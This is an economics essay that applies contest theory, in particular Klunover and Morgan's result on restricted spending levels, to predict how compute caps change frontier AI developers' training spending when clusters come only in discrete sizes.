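# How Far Compute Caps Change Frontier AI Developers' Spending When Training Investment Comes in Large Steps

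## Contests, training compute and what a cap limits

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power, or "compute", that a company may use to develop artificial intelligence. It matters most to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Each spends on compute partly because its rivals do. A cap therefore affects a developer's spending by changing both what it can buy and how much it has to fear from its rivals.

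Suppose two developers each plan a $1.5 billion cluster, a large group of chips linked so that they can train one model together. Their previous clusters cost $0.4 billion each. A new rule then forbids any cluster costing more than $1.4 billion. The developers could plausibly spend $1.4 billion each, a cut of 7 percent, or return to the $0.4 billion size, a cut of 73 percent. They could also move the money to something the rule doesn't restrict, in which case there is perhaps no cut at all. Predicting which they will choose requires a theory of why they wanted to spend $1.5 billion.

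### A contest between two developers

In economics a contest is a competition in which each rival loses what it spends whether or not it wins, and in which more spending raises the chance of winning. *An Introduction to Contests* puts elections, lawsuits, wars and patent races under this one heading. The model needs a prize value, v, which is what winning is worth to a developer in dollars, and a rule that turns spending into chances. Klunover and Morgan (2019), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, use a rule they call the logit form. If the developers spend e₁ and e₂, the first one wins with probability

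p = f(e₁) / (f(e₁) + f(e₂))

The function f converts dollars into competitive weight. It starts at zero and rises with spending, but each additional dollar adds no more weight than the one before. If neither developer spends anything, each wins with probability one half.

The best-known version is the Tullock form, f(e) = e^r, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. If one developer spends twice as much as the other, it wins two times in three with r = 1, since its chance equals its share of total spending. It wins about 59 percent of the time with r = 0.5 and 80 percent with r = 2. At r = 0 spending makes no difference, and as r grows without limit the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches 100 percent. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls the r = 1 case a lottery contest, which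 is a fair description because each dollar works like one ticket.

Besides being convenient, this shape has a theoretical justification. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, reports a 1996 proof by Stergios Skaperdas that, under some basic conditions on how chances behave, only the Tullock form leaves everyone's chances unchanged when all contestants multiply their spending by the same factor. Without that property, the odds would depend on whether one counts spending in dollars or cents. One of the basic conditions is disputable with three or more contestants. Corchón gives the example of a football league in which one team's absence changes the relative odds of the other two.

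The term "logit" can mislead here, because Corchón reserves it for an exponential rule, f(e) = exp(ke), under which only the difference in spending matters. A $1 billion lead would then be worth as much against a rival that has spent $50 billion as against one that has spent $1 billion, which is hard to believe of compute. The rule suits calendar time better, and Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies it to the dates at which competing labs reach a milestone. The exponential rule also violates Klunover and Morgan's assumptions, because exp(ke) rises at an increasing rate and is not zero when e = 0.

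With the Tullock form, the first developer's expected payoff is

v · e₁^r / (e₁^r + e₂^r) − e₁

Its best response is the e₁ that makes this as large as possible for a given e₂. At that point one more dollar of spending buys exactly one more dollar of expected prize:

v · r · e₁^(r−1) · e₂^r / (e₁^r + e₂^r)² = 1

Two identical developers face the same condition, so look for a level e at which both satisfy it together. Setting e₁ = e₂ = e turns the left side into rv/(4e), and the condition becomes

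e* = rv/4

This is the uncapped equilibrium, the amount each developer spends when it can choose any level and neither gains by changing alone. For r up to 1, the payoff curve is concave, so this amount maximizes each developer's payoff. For r between 1 and 2, the formula still holds for two identical rivals, but the proof takes more care. Above 2 it fails, because each developer would be spending more than half the prize and would do better to stay out.

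If v is $4 billion and r is 1, e* is $1 billion for each developer. Each has an even chance of winning $4 billion, so its expected winnings are $2 billion and its expected net payoff is $1 billion. If one developer raises its spending to $1.2 billion, its chance of winning rises to 54.5 percent, but its expected net payoff falls to about $0.98 billion. The payoff also falls to about $0.98 billion if the developer cuts its spending to $0.8 billion.

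For r = 1, the best response is e₁ = √(v·e₂) − e₂. In this example, it is $0.75 billion against a rival that spends $0.25 billion, $1 billion against one that spends $1 billion, $0.75 billion against one that spends $2.25 billion, and nothing against one that spends $4 billion or more. The best response rises with the rival's spending, peaks at the equilibrium, and then falls as chasing the rival becomes poor value. Klunover and Morgan credit the general version of this result to Huseyin Yildirim. Because of this pattern, a cap that holds one developer to $0.25 billion also lowers what an unrestricted rival wants to spend.

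Much of the spending in a contest cancels out. If both developers spent $0.1 billion, each would still have an even chance of winning and would net $1.9 billion instead of the current $1 billion. Neither can bring this about alone, because a developer whose rival spends $0.1 billion does best by spending about $0.53 billion. A cap that binds both developers could in principle leave both richer.

### How well the picture fits frontier AI

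Some people who run these companies describe their position this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured slowing down if every competitor did the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. They were thinking about safety more than money, but the structure is the one described above, in which each company is constrained by what the other does.

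*The AI investment race* (2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, models the AI build-out as a contest for a few dominant positions and calibrates the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and around three times that level where demand responds less to price. Fortune (2026) reported a related BIS finding that the sector's total payoffs minus its investment costs shrink as competition pushes spending up. These results come from models that assume a contest, so they cannot prove that one exists, but they do show that the assumption is compatible with real balance sheets.

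The Tullock form also has some independent support. Klunover and Morgan cite work by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe showing that certain patent races are strategically equivalent to contests of this type. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that the wider family the Tullock form belongs to can be derived in four ways, including from random noise in performance and from explicit models of how the contest works.

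How much of their spending developers can recover depends on whether they own or rent their chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and spending, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. They can't resell an hour of rented computing once they have used it. SpaceX, by contrast, builds its own data centers and now rents out some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. If a developer can recover a fraction s of its outlay, each dollar it spends has a net cost of 1 − s, and the same algebra gives e* = rv/(4(1 − s)). If half the outlay is recoverable, e* in the example rises from $1 billion to $2 billion.

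Losers also earn revenue. The six leading Chinese AI firms take in about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The contest formula can account for this if the prize is the gap between what the winner and the runner-up earn. If the winner earns $5 billion and the runner-up $1 billion, the prize is $4 billion. A firm's expected payoff in billions is then 1 + 4p − e, where p is its chance of winning and e is its spending, and the fixed $1 billion doesn't affect any of its decisions. This works only while the runner-up's income is fixed. If that income grows with the runner-up's own spending, part of that spending is ordinary investment, which the formula leaves out.

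Developers also don't compete for a single prize. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers of large language models as rivals in several fields at once, such as mathematics, coding and science. In its data, the frontier gets more crowded over time, while developers keep distinct strengths and usage spreads out among them. The single-prize model can be adjusted by treating p as a share of a divisible market instead of the chance of winning all of it. Expected profit is the same under both readings, so e* does not change for a developer that cares only about expected profit. *An Introduction to Contests* notes that the two readings may not be equivalent in contests played over time if a contestant can go bankrupt, which is a real possibility in an industry that borrows this much. The adjustment also doesn't account for a developer that could leave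 mathematics to a rival and put its money into coding.

The prize may grow with the rivals' spending, since better models can create a larger market. Corchón proves that equilibrium spending rises when merit adds to the prize in this way, so assuming a fixed v probably underestimates spending.

The harder problem is that developers compete repeatedly, while the contest above happens once, with both choosing before either sees the other's choice. Frontier leads are short, and Epoch AI infers that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage without building better models. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance over time, earn profits throughout, and watch each other. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both firms grows as the technology advances. When that risk is high relative to the gain from continuing, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, and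 how quickly it can see the rival stop becomes decisive. A one-shot contest leaves out these interactions. It is better suited to the narrower question of how large a cluster to order for the next generation of models, because developers must commit the money before they see a rival's results.

### FLOP, runs, clusters and dollars

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A training run is the process in which a cluster passes data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well, and the run's training compute is the total count of FLOP it takes. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Twice that amount, 10^27, would be enough to repeat the entire training of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 a million times, according to Transformer's *Where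 have the really big AI models gone?*

Getting from FLOP to dollars takes three more numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that the run achieves in practice. With their chip speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, 25 percent utilization and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 560 million chip-hours and costs about $1.1 billion. Their ranges of 15 to 35 percent for utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 for the price put the cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. This illustrates the conversion and is not an estimate of xAI's actual bill, but it shows that the same FLOP limit can correspond to sums of money that differ nearly fivefold.

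The final run, which produces the released model, is also a small part of a developer's work. Developers first run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that never reach the public. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Three companies are a small sample, and these are shares of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

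A developer's total compute is larger still, because it includes inference, the work of answering customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with roughly half of that year's compute going to R&D and half to inference. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, many times the $1.5 billion in the example.

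The word "cap" may refer to any of these quantities. Denain and Wu observe that people who discuss compute thresholds often mean the FLOP in a final training run. With OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a rule that halved every final run would directly affect about $250 million of a $5 billion R&D compute budget, or 5 percent. A cap on total compute, whether it counts chips or electric power, also limits experiments and, unless the rule exempts it, service to customers. A cap on dollars covers whatever the law defines as spending, and it loosens with time. By Epoch AI's figures, compute in frontier runs has grown 5 times a year since 2020 while training costs have grown 3.5 times, so a dollar has bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year. A FLOP cap permits less spending on a run over time, since at this rate a run that costs $1.4 billion today will cost about $1 billion in a year.

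The rule in the opening example instead limits the price of one cluster. If computing power is proportional to price, a run that would have taken 90 days on the $1.5 billion cluster takes 96 days on a $1.4 billion cluster and uses the same number of FLOP. Developers can also spread a run across several clusters, which Epoch AI mentions as a way to keep scaling when runs cannot get any longer. In the contest formula, e is the total dollars a developer puts into training for one round of competition, so a limit on anything else, such as FLOP or the price of one cluster, has to be converted to that total before its effect on e* can be worked out.

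## What happens in a contest when only some spending levels are available

The formula e* = rv/4 assumes that a developer can spend any amount, but large purchases often come only in certain sizes. A developer may be choosing between the cluster size it already runs and the next generation, with nothing practical in between. Klunover and Morgan (2018), in *Contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, give the example of a country that might need only a few aircraft to contain a crisis overseas but can't get them there without an aircraft carrier, so it has to choose between a large operation and none. Their paper, finalized in 2020, works out what two identical rivals do when their choices are limited in this way.

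The available set, S, contains the spending levels a developer can choose. It may consist of a few isolated amounts, a continuous range, or both. The lower neighbour, L, is the highest available level below e*, and the upper neighbour, H, is the lowest available level above it. If e* is available, both developers spend e*, as before. Klunover and Morgan prove that if e* isn't available, either both spend L or both spend H, except in an exact tie, when any combination of the two is stable.

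The result requires fairly few assumptions. The function f, which converts dollars into competitive weight, must be concave, which for the Tullock form means r is at most 1. Both developers must value the prize equally, care only about expected profit and choose from the same set of spending levels. Both neighbouring spending levels must also exist, which a hard cap can prevent.

Klunover and Morgan describe the outcome as near the unconstrained equilibrium, e*, but "near" here means the next available spending level above or below e*. If e* is $1 billion and the only options are to spend nothing or $1.9 billion, both options count as near, although each is about $1 billion away.

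### One of any two levels is always the better choice

Take the contest from the opening example, with v = $4 billion, r = 1 and so e* = $1 billion. Assume that each developer buys one cluster and spends on nothing else, so that the price of the cluster is its whole training outlay. Clusters come in two sizes, at $0.4 billion and $1.5 billion. A developer's expected net payoff, in billions of dollars, is then:

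| | Rival spends 0.4 | Rival spends 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer spends 0.4 | 1.600 | 0.442 |
| Developer spends 1.5 | 1.658 | 0.500 |

Moving up from $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion is worth $0.058 billion in the left column and $0.058 billion in the right. The match is exact, and it would be exact for any other pair of sizes. Write E(x, y) for the payoff of a developer that spends x while its rival spends y. Then

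E(x, y) − E(y, y) = E(x, x) − E(y, x)

On the left is the gain from spending x instead of y when the rival spends y. On the right is the gain from the same switch when the rival spends x. To check that they are equal, recall that two developers who spend the same amount each win half the time, and that the two chances of winning always add up to one. Both sides then reduce to

A(x, y) = v · (p(x, y) − ½) − (x − y)

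where p(x, y) is the chance of winning with x against y. A(x, y) is the advantage of x over y: the extra expected prize minus the extra cost. A developer that can choose only x or y, against a rival with the same two options, therefore doesn't have to guess what the rival will do. If x has the advantage, x is the better choice either way.

This is surprising, because a developer with a free choice does care what its rival spends. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) points out that a contest is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Adding the rival's spending to each developer's payoff and subtracting v/2 makes the two payoffs always sum to zero. Neither adjustment depends on the developer's own choice, so its best choice stays the same. In the adjusted game, whatever a developer spending x gains against a rival spending y, the rival loses, and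 equal spending gives both zero. So "x beats y" means the same thing for both developers.

*Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) already contained a result similar to the identity that Klunover and Morgan believed was new. It showed that in any symmetric zero-sum game with two options, the payoff splits into one part that depends on a player's own choice and another that depends on its opponent's. A player's own choice therefore has the same value against every opponent.

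The identity also applies in more cases than the theorem. It doesn't require concavity, so it covers decisiveness above 1, and it still holds if costs rise faster than spending. The theorem's restrictions are needed when there are more than two spending levels.

### Why neither developer goes past the neighbours

The next part of the proof uses two familiar properties of the contest with free choice. The payoff curve is concave, so it has a single peak, and a developer's best response is never higher than e*, however large its rival's budget. It follows that a developer whose rival spends less than e* wants to spend more than that rival.

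No developer would spend more than H. A developer's payoff peaks at a spending level no higher than e*, and H is already above e*, so spending beyond H only lowers the payoff further.

Suppose both developers spend L or less, and one spends less than the other. The higher amount is still below e*, so the best response to it is higher still. By concavity, the low spender gains by at least matching its rival. Now suppose both spend the same amount, y, below L. By the same reasoning, a developer facing a rival at L would prefer L to y. By the identity, it would also prefer L to y against a rival at y, so each developer wants to move up to L. The only stable pair in this region is therefore both developers spending L.

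The remaining case has one developer at H and the other at some y below L. This pair is stable only if the high spender doesn't prefer y and the low spender doesn't prefer H. By the identity, H has the same advantage over y for both developers, so both conditions hold only if that advantage is exactly zero. But then the high spender, facing a rival at y, would do better at L, because L is better than y and H is only as good as y. So this pair isn't stable either.

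Only L and H are left, and the identity makes one of them the better choice unless they tie. The last step is to check that no other available level is better than the winner. If both developers spend L, anything lower is worse by the argument above, and anything beyond H is worse than H. If both spend H and neither wants to drop to L, concavity makes any larger drop worse still.

Klunover and Morgan prove separately that developers who randomize also choose only between L and H. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Discrete Tullock Contests*, Bilò, Mavronicolas and colleagues prove a related result for any number of players in the r = 1 contest. Given its rivals' choices, each player has at most two best responses, and if it has two, they are consecutive levels on either side of the amount it would choose if every level were available. The result doesn't establish which levels the players choose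 in equilibrium, which is the harder part of the two-player proof.

### Which neighbour they choose

Klunover and Morgan define an indifference level, ê, as the lower spending level that would be exactly as attractive as a given H. Both developers choose L if it is above ê and H if L is below ê. As long as H is no more than v/2, there is exactly one such level between zero and e*, and it falls as H rises because a more expensive upper option is less attractive.

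When H is above v/2, the developers always choose L. If both chose H, each would win half the time and lose money on average. Spending nothing against a rival at H gives a payoff of zero, and because the payoff curve is concave, every level between zero and H does better than H. The threshold of half the prize is the same for every concave f.

Near the indifference level, a small change in the available spending levels can have a large effect on how much developers spend. In Klunover and Morgan's example, a developer can spend nothing or any amount from just above v/2 up to v. If the prize is worth $4 billion and the cheapest cluster costs $2.01 billion, neither developer buys one, and each expects to net $2 billion. If the cheapest cluster instead costs $1.99 billion, both buy it, and each expects to net $10 million. A 1 percent fall in the price of the smallest cluster thus raises their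 combined spending from zero to $3.98 billion, nearly the full value of the prize. Each developer is $10 million better off buying, whatever its rival does, but when both buy, each is almost $2 billion worse off than if neither had.

Klunover and Morgan don't give a formula for ê, since it depends on f. For the Tullock form with r = 1, a few lines of algebra are enough. The chance of winning with x against y is x/(x + y), so the advantage becomes

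A(x, y) = (x − y) · (v / (2(x + y)) − 1)

If x is the larger amount, the first bracket is positive, so the whole expression is positive only when x + y is below v/2. Both developers therefore choose H if L + H is less than v/2, and L if it is more. Because v/2 is twice e*, they choose whichever level is closer to e* in dollars. They are indifferent between the two when L equals ê = v/2 − H.

The formula applies to any two levels, not only L and H, and the one closer to e* beats the other. So when r = 1, the theorem reduces to a nearest-level rule, under which both developers spend the available amount closest to e*. If developers can recover part of what they spend, e* is higher, but the rule is the same.

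In the example, the larger cluster costs $1.5 billion, which is $0.5 billion from e*, and the smaller costs $0.4 billion, which is $0.6 billion from e*, so both developers buy the larger one. It is better by only $58 million, on a purchase of $1.5 billion. If the prize were worth less than $3.8 billion instead of $4 billion, both would stay with the smaller cluster. They would also do so if the smaller cluster cost a little over $0.5 billion, because it would then be closer to e* than the larger one.

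With r below 1, distance in dollars is no longer quite the right measure. The condition for choosing H becomes

H − L < (v/2) · tanh(r · ln(H/L) / 2)

where ln is the natural logarithm and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that rises from zero and levels off at 1. It appears here because (H^r − L^r)/(H^r + L^r), which is twice the amount by which the high spender's chance of winning exceeds one half, can be rewritten as tanh(r · ln(H/L)/2). The left side of the condition is the extra cost of H, and the right side is the extra expected prize. If L is zero, the tanh term equals 1 and the condition is simply that H is below v/2. With r = 1, it reduces to the nearest-level rule.

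Lower decisiveness favours the upper neighbour if e* stays the same. Since e* = rv/4, holding e* at $1 billion while r falls from 1 to 0.5 means raising the prize, v, from $4 billion to $8 billion. The table gives the highest H, in billions of dollars, that both developers would still choose over L when e* is $1 billion.

| Lower neighbour | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
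| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

At r = 0.5, the winner is the level whose square root is closer to the square root of e*. As r falls, the outcome depends more on ratios and less on dollar distances. From e* = $1 billion, a drop to $0.1 billion is a factor of ten, while a rise to $2.8 billion is a factor of less than three.

Decisiveness therefore matters most when the gap between levels is wide. With levels of $0.3 billion and $1.8 billion and the same e*, both developers spend $0.3 billion if r is 1 and $1.8 billion if r is 0.5. Nobody has measured r for frontier AI well enough to tell which is right, so in a close case like this one both answers remain possible, and there is no good reason to average them.

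### What a hard cap does

A hard cap forbids every spending level above a limit. If the limit is at or above H, both neighbours remain available and spending doesn't change, even if the cap rules out much larger clusters, because neither developer was going to buy them.

If the limit is below H and no other level is available between e* and the limit, e* has no upper neighbour. Klunover and Morgan's theorem then no longer applies as stated, but the steps of its proof are enough to find the equilibrium. Let m be the largest permitted level, which is below e*. If the two developers spend different amounts, the lower spender gains by at least matching the higher, because the higher amount is still below e*. If they spend the same amount and it is less than m, each gains by moving up to m, by the identity. If both spend m, neither wants to spend less and the limit stops them from spending more.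 So the only equilibrium is for both to spend m.

However, m is not the best choice against every rival. Under a cap of $0.9 billion, a developer whose rival spent only $0.04 billion would do best by spending $0.36 billion. But that rival would then have a reason to spend more, and the two would keep adjusting their spending until both reached the cap.

Duersch and colleagues prove more generally that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of options and single-peaked payoffs has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. A contest between identical developers fits this description after the adjustment above, so any finite list of cluster sizes has a stable outcome, whether or not it includes one above e*. The guarantee can fail if a limit is badly worded. If a law allows any amount strictly less than $0.9 billion, there is no largest permitted amount, and a developer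 can always get slightly closer to the limit. In practice, a developer can't increase its spending by less than the price of one chip, so there is a largest amount it can spend within the limit.

In the opening example, suppose that clusters cost $0.1 billion, $0.4 billion, $1.5 billion or $5 billion, that e* is $1 billion and that r is 1. These sizes keep the arithmetic simple, and the real steps may be larger or smaller. Without a cap, both developers spend $1.5 billion. The effect of a $1.4 billion cap depends on which sizes below it suppliers can deliver.

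If only the existing sizes are available, both developers cut their spending by 73 percent, to $0.4 billion. If suppliers produce one new cluster priced exactly at the limit of $1.4 billion, both developers buy it because it is closer to e* than the $0.4 billion cluster, and spending falls by 7 percent. If suppliers can deliver any size, both developers spend $1 billion, which is 33 percent less than before. The new sizes cause this entire fall, because developers who could choose any size would not spend more than $1 billion even without the cap.

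The table extends this to other limits, with spending per developer in billions of dollars.

| Cap | Existing sizes only | Existing sizes and one at the cap | Any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When developers can choose only existing sizes, spending falls in steps as the cap tightens. Lowering the cap from $5 billion to $1.5 billion has no effect, but lowering it by another dollar cuts spending by 73 percent. Further tightening then has no effect until the cap drops below $0.4 billion, so a legislature that lowered it from $1.4 billion to $0.5 billion would not reduce training spending. Just below $0.4 billion, spending falls by 75 percent from that level.

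When clusters of any size are available, caps above $1 billion have no effect, and caps below it reduce spending dollar for dollar. When suppliers build one cluster to the legal limit, spending equals the cap from $1.5 billion down. Lowering the cap from $1.4 billion to $1.1 billion therefore reduces spending by 21 percent if suppliers build to the limit and has no effect in the other two cases.

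The developers themselves may welcome the larger cut, which raises each one's expected net payoff from $0.5 billion to $1.6 billion.

These predictions hold for a wide range of v. An outside observer can't see v or e*, but can infer a range for e* from what developers buy. Suppose both choose the $1.5 billion cluster when $0.4 billion and $5 billion clusters are also for sale. With r = 1, the nearest-level rule puts e* between $0.95 billion and $3.25 billion. With r = 0.5, the range is about $0.86 billion to $3 billion. For every value in either range, a $1.4 billion cap leads each developer to spend $0.4 billion if only existing sizes are available, and $1.4 billion if suppliers build a cluster to the limit. The exact value of e* matters only when developers can buy any size. They would then spend $1 billion if e* were $1 billion, but the full $1.4 billion if it were $2 billion. A list of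 the sizes that suppliers can deliver is therefore more useful for predicting a cap's effect than a better estimate of the prize.

### When spending goes up

In some contests, a cap can raise spending instead. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale found in 1998 that a limit on bids may raise the total that two lobbyists spend in an all-pay auction, where the higher bidder wins for certain. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that this effect doesn't occur in a lottery contest, where r = 1. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, study contests with several players in which a higher bid doesn't guarantee victory, and find that total bids are highest without a cap.

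A cap that only removes levels also does not increase spending when two identical developers choose from a limited set. If the cap leaves H in place, spending does not change. If it removes every level above e*, both developers spend L, the largest remaining level, whereas before the cap each spent L or H.

Spending can rise when a new level becomes available. Suppose the available clusters cost $0.2 billion and $2 billion, e* is $1 billion, and r = 1. The smaller cluster is $0.8 billion away from e* and the larger is $1 billion away, so both developers spend $0.2 billion and expect to net $1.8 billion. Then a supplier introduces a $1.2 billion cluster. It is only $0.2 billion away from e*, so both developers buy it. Spending rises sixfold and each developer's expected net payoff falls to $0.8 billion. This happens even though the new cluster is no better value per dollar. It is cheap enough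 to be worth buying to get ahead of a rival, and a developer that didn't buy it would fall behind if its rival did.

A cap of $1.2 billion could have this result if it gave suppliers a common target to design for. The cap would then remove a $2 billion cluster that nobody was buying and lead suppliers to offer a $1.2 billion cluster that both developers want. Contest theory can't be used to predict whether suppliers would respond this way. Because they might, a regulator should look at what developers are buying now before assuming that a cap can only reduce spending.

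New sizes move spending toward e*, whether it starts above or below. In the example with clusters at $0.4 billion and $1.5 billion, any new size strictly between $0.5 billion and $1.5 billion would lower spending, since it would be closer to e* than the $1.5 billion cluster. Removing a size can move spending away from e*. With clusters at $0.2 billion, $0.5 billion and $1.6 billion, both developers spend $0.5 billion. If the supplier discontinues the $0.5 billion cluster, they move up to $1.6 billion, because the only alternative, $0.2 billion, is further from e*. A rule that made mid-sized clusters uneconomic could unintentionally have the same effect.

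### When law determines the available set

Klunover and Morgan list technology, politics, rules, laws and regulations among the things that may limit a contestant's options. Their proof does not depend on why a spending level is missing. A $1.5 billion cluster is absent from S whether no one can manufacture it or no one may legally operate it, and the developers' calculations are the same in both cases.

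The proof assumes that S is fixed before the contest begins, known to both developers, the same for both, and unaffected by what either does. These assumptions are reasonable for a chip factory's product range over a year or two. They are less reasonable for a law, since developers can influence it, prepare for it and expect it to change.

The technology industry has influenced recent American AI laws and proposals, although these deal with safety duties and not limits on spending. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes a law on catastrophic AI risks that California weakened after lobbying by the industry. The state has since moved the other way, and in November 2026 it announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In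 *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic, itself a frontier AI developer, had been circulating to lawmakers, and judges it much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. Within days of the leak of the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

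Developers have reason to lobby over which spending levels remain available. In the example, a cap that takes both of them from $1.5 billion to $0.4 billion is worth $1.1 billion to each. Two identical developers who cared only about this contest should therefore lobby for the cap and against any new cluster size just below it. If developers resist a real spending cap, that would suggest that some assumption has failed. They may not be identical, they may expect the prize to grow with what they spend, or they may doubt that the cap will hold their rivals back. If a developer can shape the rule to suit its own costs, the two may also no longer have the same options. Unequal options, like unequal prizes, can produce outcomes the theorem does not cover.

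A cap can have no effect on a whole generation of clusters if developers know it is coming. Suppose the $1.4 billion limit applies only to orders placed after a date known in advance. Until then, each developer can order the $1.5 billion cluster, or wait and be limited to the $0.4 billion one. This is the same choice as in the payoff table, so both order the larger cluster before the deadline, and the cap doesn't reduce spending in that round. A developer that waited while its rival ordered would expect to net $0.442 billion, compared with $1.6 billion if both had waited.

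Expectations can also work in the regulator's favour. The larger cluster is better by only $58 million, so a 6 percent chance of a $1 billion fine, which adds an expected cost of $60 million, would reverse the decision. This assumes that the fine depends only on buying the larger cluster and doesn't affect the chance of winning. Both developers would then stay at $0.4 billion even if the fine were never imposed. The threat works because the original decision was close. If e* were $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the larger cluster would be better by about $1.2 billion, and the same threat wouldn't change the decision.

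Over longer periods, revising the cap becomes a problem. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which by his account is about 100 times below the leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold could burden smaller developers and so help the best-funded laboratories. If the compute in frontier runs keeps growing fivefold a year, even a fixed limit that starts at the frontier will, in just under three years, be 100 times below the level developers would otherwise have reached. Developers know that legislators will be under pressure to raise it.

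An expected revision to the limit may not matter much for a single purchase, because a developer that must order a cluster this year can take this year's limit as given, and the theorem applies. The theorem fits less well if the new limit will depend on what developers do now. If a regulator resets the limit each year to match the largest existing cluster, a developer that spends more this year also has more options next year, and the one-round payoff leaves out that benefit.

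The most damaging change is to make one developer's options depend on the other's purchases. A limit on their combined compute does this, as does a fixed national supply of chips or power, but a separate limit on each developer doesn't. *When Less is More* (2010), a working paper from the University of Queensland, studies lotteries in which the organizer fixes the total number of tickets. Bidders in these lotteries can spend almost the full value of the prize. In the paper's laboratory experiment, fixing the total raised significantly more revenue than an ordinary lottery did.

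A combined limit can raise total spending. Suppose two developers compete for a $4 billion prize with r = 1, under a combined limit of $3.9 billion, and each expects the other to use whatever part of the limit it leaves. Each then expects the full $3.9 billion to be spent, so a developer that spends e billion dollars expects to win with probability e/3.9. Each dollar brings in about $1.03 of expected prize, so both developers want as much of the allowance as they can get. Together they spend $3.9 billion, compared with $2 billion if there were no limit.

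## How large the steps in training investment are

The effect of a cap depends on which spending levels it leaves available, so a forecast has to start by listing them. The list varies with how far ahead a developer is planning. A company choosing its next training run already has its chips, while a company planning for 2028 may still be looking for land with a grid connection. In each case, the forecast needs the nearest levels below (L) and above (H) what the developer would spend if it could choose any amount.

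The ratio of the higher level to the lower, k = H/L, measures how much the steps matter. With r = 1, developers choose the available level closest to e*. The gap is largest when e* is halfway between L and H, where it equals a fraction (k − 1)/(k + 1) of e*. If a hard cap rules out H and nobody builds a new size under the limit, developers who were at H drop to L, and their spending falls by a fraction 1 − 1/k. Both formulas follow from the nearest-level rule.

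| Ratio k | Largest possible distance from e* | Cut if a cap removes H |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.26 | 12% | 21% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |

The two clusters in the opening example have a ratio of 3.75. The theorem still holds at a ratio of 1.01, but a forecaster could ignore it and assume that developers can spend any amount.

### Sites and power

The slowest decision is where to put the chips. A site needs a large power connection, permits and a builder, and the largest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November 2026 the biggest was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.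 Colossus 2, owned by xAI's parent SpaceX, had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

The research firm Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of data center capacity costs about $35 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares this estimate with Nvidia's own figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI also estimates $35 billion for the 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle site, as Tech Jack Solutions reported in May 2026. If a developer had to buy such a site whole or not at all, each step in its investment would be tens of billions of dollars.

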